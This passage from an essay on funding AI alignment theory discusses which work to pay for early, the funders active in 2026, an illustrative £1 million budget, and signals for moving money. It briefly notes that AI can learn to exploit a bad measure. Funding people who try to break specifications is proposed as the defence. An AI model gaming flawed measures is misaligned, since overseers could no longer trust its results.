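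The case against funding is clearest for general-purpose theorem provers and coding agents, because AI companies will build them anyway. ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning strand for this reason. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) estimates that outsiders can bring forward the most commercially attractive applications by only weeks or months, but might bring forward tools with few paying customers by many months or even years.

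Tools with few customers are worth paying for, such as software that helps agent theorists compare a Lean definition with their informal one. Adapting general tools to a single research programme, as ARC wants its automation lead to do, is also worth paying for. Forethought points out that a tool can be a good investment even if the next model will make it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period.

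Routine proofs can usually wait too. A funder who pays a mathematician now to prove a lemma that nobody needs for two years is probably wasting money. The exception is a proof or counterexample that decides what researchers do next. If an AI can refute a definition this week, researchers don't have to spend the next six months building on it.

### Work to pay for early

Definitions and lists of precise open problems have the strongest case for early funding. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says current models are much worse at this kind of judgement than the best human researchers. Much of the work also has to be done one step at a time, which favours starting early. A useful list would give each problem's formal statement, its simplest cases, the approaches that have failed and why the answer matters. Once the list is public,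 anyone with spare computing power can attempt the problems, so its authors don't have to persuade an AI company to work on them.

Specifications and checkers will matter more as proofs get easier to produce, because people will rely on more proofs about each specification. Forethought recommends paying for ways to measure performance on important tasks, partly because AI can learn rapidly from a good measure. Because AI can just as easily learn to exploit a bad measure, part of the money should go to people who try to break the specifications. For important theorems, a funder could pay someone to translate the statement into Lean independently, as a researcher happened to do for natural latents.

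It takes time to train people who can judge the results. A doctorate may take longer than the time left, so funders who expect short timelines should mostly help experienced mathematicians and computer scientists move into alignment. Younger researchers still need some support. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers may leave younger ones with fewer opportunities.

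Computing power and access to models are worth securing in advance, preferably by a group, because a small team can't afford the security that an AI company might demand. Resolution hopes to spread that cost over many research projects, and a funder with a small budget could help its grantees join such an arrangement. Credits with two model providers would also protect grantees if a government or company withdrew one provider's best model.

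Slow data collection has to start early because later funding can't make up for lost years. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, where scientists follow people for decades. AI can analyse the data later, but it can't go back and take the measurements. World models of biology also depend on data that takes years to collect. Agent theory instead needs a record of researchers' working notes and conversations, which Forethought suggests saving so that AI can learn from them. Published papers rarely explain why a researcher abandoned a definition, and the researcher may have forgotten the reason by the time an AI proposes it again.

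### Who pays for theory in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of this money does not go to theory, but its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution.

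Resolution's founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They plan to combine this work with other areas, possibly including agent theory, and to automate as much of it as they can. They hope to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about training, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not aim to prove that real neural networks are safe. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

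The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs with governments, companies and charities, also supports some theory. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts total funding at over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. About £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, which, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, wanted to support conceptual work outside the large companies. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, but according to the project's website, the project is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

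Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers most of the smaller sources. Nobody publishes a funding total for theory alone, so the table includes some programmes that combine theory with other work.

| Funder | Amount | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Resolution's theory and experiments |
| ARIA | £59 million | Safeguarded AI, until late 2027 |
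| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | 60 projects, some of them theoretical |
| Coefficient Giving | $10 million to start | An institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63 million in its 2026 main round | 115 grants, mostly to reduce extinction risk and only partly for research |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | $207,000 so far in 2026 | Grants and prizes for research on AI that accepts correction |
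| ILIAD | Not published | Foundational alignment research, including by independent researchers |

Resolution's grant is more than four times as large as all 60 of the Alignment Project's grants combined, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other groups, but one organisation's judgement will still strongly influence which theories people develop. Independent researchers are in a much weaker position. The Corrigibility Research Fund made eight awards in its first round, which had more than 100 applicants. A programme that depends on one or two people can also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth because it objected to some of his public statements, though it had already paid him a smaller grant.

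Small grants can still make a difference. Four donors on Manifund gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that this stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, by the time Resolution received its grant. The calculation shows that Timaeus became very good at attracting support, but not that it made AI safer, and Manifund is assessing its own work. Still, the grant let researchers start early, giving them three years of work that later funding couldn't have replaced.

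### A £1 million budget

A funder with £1 million to spend on a theory programme over two years has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end. The table gives a reasonable budget for each of two cases. In the first, proofs become 50 times cheaper but AI remains poor at choosing definitions. In the second, AI also learns to choose good definitions. The amounts are illustrative, and a biology programme would need far more for data.

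| Spending | Only proofs get cheaper | AI also chooses good definitions |
|---|---|---|
| General tools that AI companies will build | £0 | £0 |
| Proofs needed immediately | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Savings for AI labour in two years | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Definitions and open problems | £350,000 | £100,000 |
| Specifications, checkers and tests of definitions | £200,000 | £260,000 |
| Training people to judge results | £200,000 | £240,000 |
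| Computing power and model access | £100,000 | £180,000 |
| Slow data and research records | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The savings for proofs can be small because £30,000 will buy as much in two years as £1.5 million does now. Waiting makes sense even if things go fairly badly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the funder can't get access to a suitable model. The expected value of the savings is then

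*0.8 × 50 × £30,000 = £1.2 million*

of proofs at today's prices. If the price of computing also rose 15-fold, and the proofs became 15 times as expensive as a result, the figure would be £80,000, which is still more than the £30,000 of proofs the funder could buy today. The risk of losing access is therefore a poor reason to buy routine proofs early. It is a much better reason not to save the whole million, since one withdrawal could then leave the programme with nothing.

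The £350,000 for definitions would pay two researchers £87,500 a year each for two years. If AI learns to choose good definitions, most of their work will cost less later, so this funding falls by £250,000. The remaining £100,000 is needed because somebody still has to say what a definition must achieve, and because transformative AI might arrive before AI that can help with this work. Nesov's argument also applies here, since the AI will do better if it has some human attempts to start from.

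The £250,000 moves to computing power, AI labour, tests and training. Spending on tests and training rises because people would have many more definitions to judge and would need evidence that the AI had learned to choose well. A funder who saved that money too would leave nobody ready to notice if the AI chose a wrong definition.

Both budgets spend £750,000 the same way, so the funder can commit that much without knowing which assumption is right. The funder can release the remaining £250,000 in stages, much as Coefficient Giving made part of Resolution's grant conditional. The researchers could start on definitions in the first year, and the funder could decide at the end of that year whether to keep funding that work.

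### Evidence that should move the money

The most important evidence would be an AI proposing a definition that researchers hadn't thought of and that survived their serious attempts to break it. They could check whether the definition predicted the behaviour of networks hidden from the AI. One success could be luck, but several in different areas would justify moving money from writing definitions to testing them. A weaker sign would be a model that agreed with experienced safety researchers about which proposals were better as often as those researchers agreed with one another. Fable 5 agreed with them less often than that.

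A funder can measure the price of proofs directly by keeping a fixed set of unsolved lemmas and paying for attempts on a few of them every six months, counting the cost of failed attempts, people's time and computing. If the price is going to fall 50-fold in two years, it should fall about sevenfold in the first. If it hardly fell, hiring more mathematicians now would make sense. If it fell faster than expected, even the £20,000 for immediate proofs might be too much.

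Funders would have reason to spend savings sooner and put more into shared, secure access if another leading model were forcibly withdrawn, especially for months, or if several companies decided to sell their best models only to approved customers. Both steps would be less urgent if models that anyone can download could do the same mathematics, because nobody can take those models back.

Funders should also watch for mistakes in the statements that people prove. Lean code can fail to state the intended theorem, as it did for some of OpenAI's October results. If independent translators found that this happened often in a safety programme, the programme would need more money for checking before it paid for more proofs.

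Some results should lead funders to end a grant. If ARC still can't explain small trained networks after a year of much better AI help, that would be strong evidence that its approach won't work on large ones. An agent theory programme should lose its funding if its definitions keep failing tests its researchers chose in advance, even if AI can prove many theorems about them.
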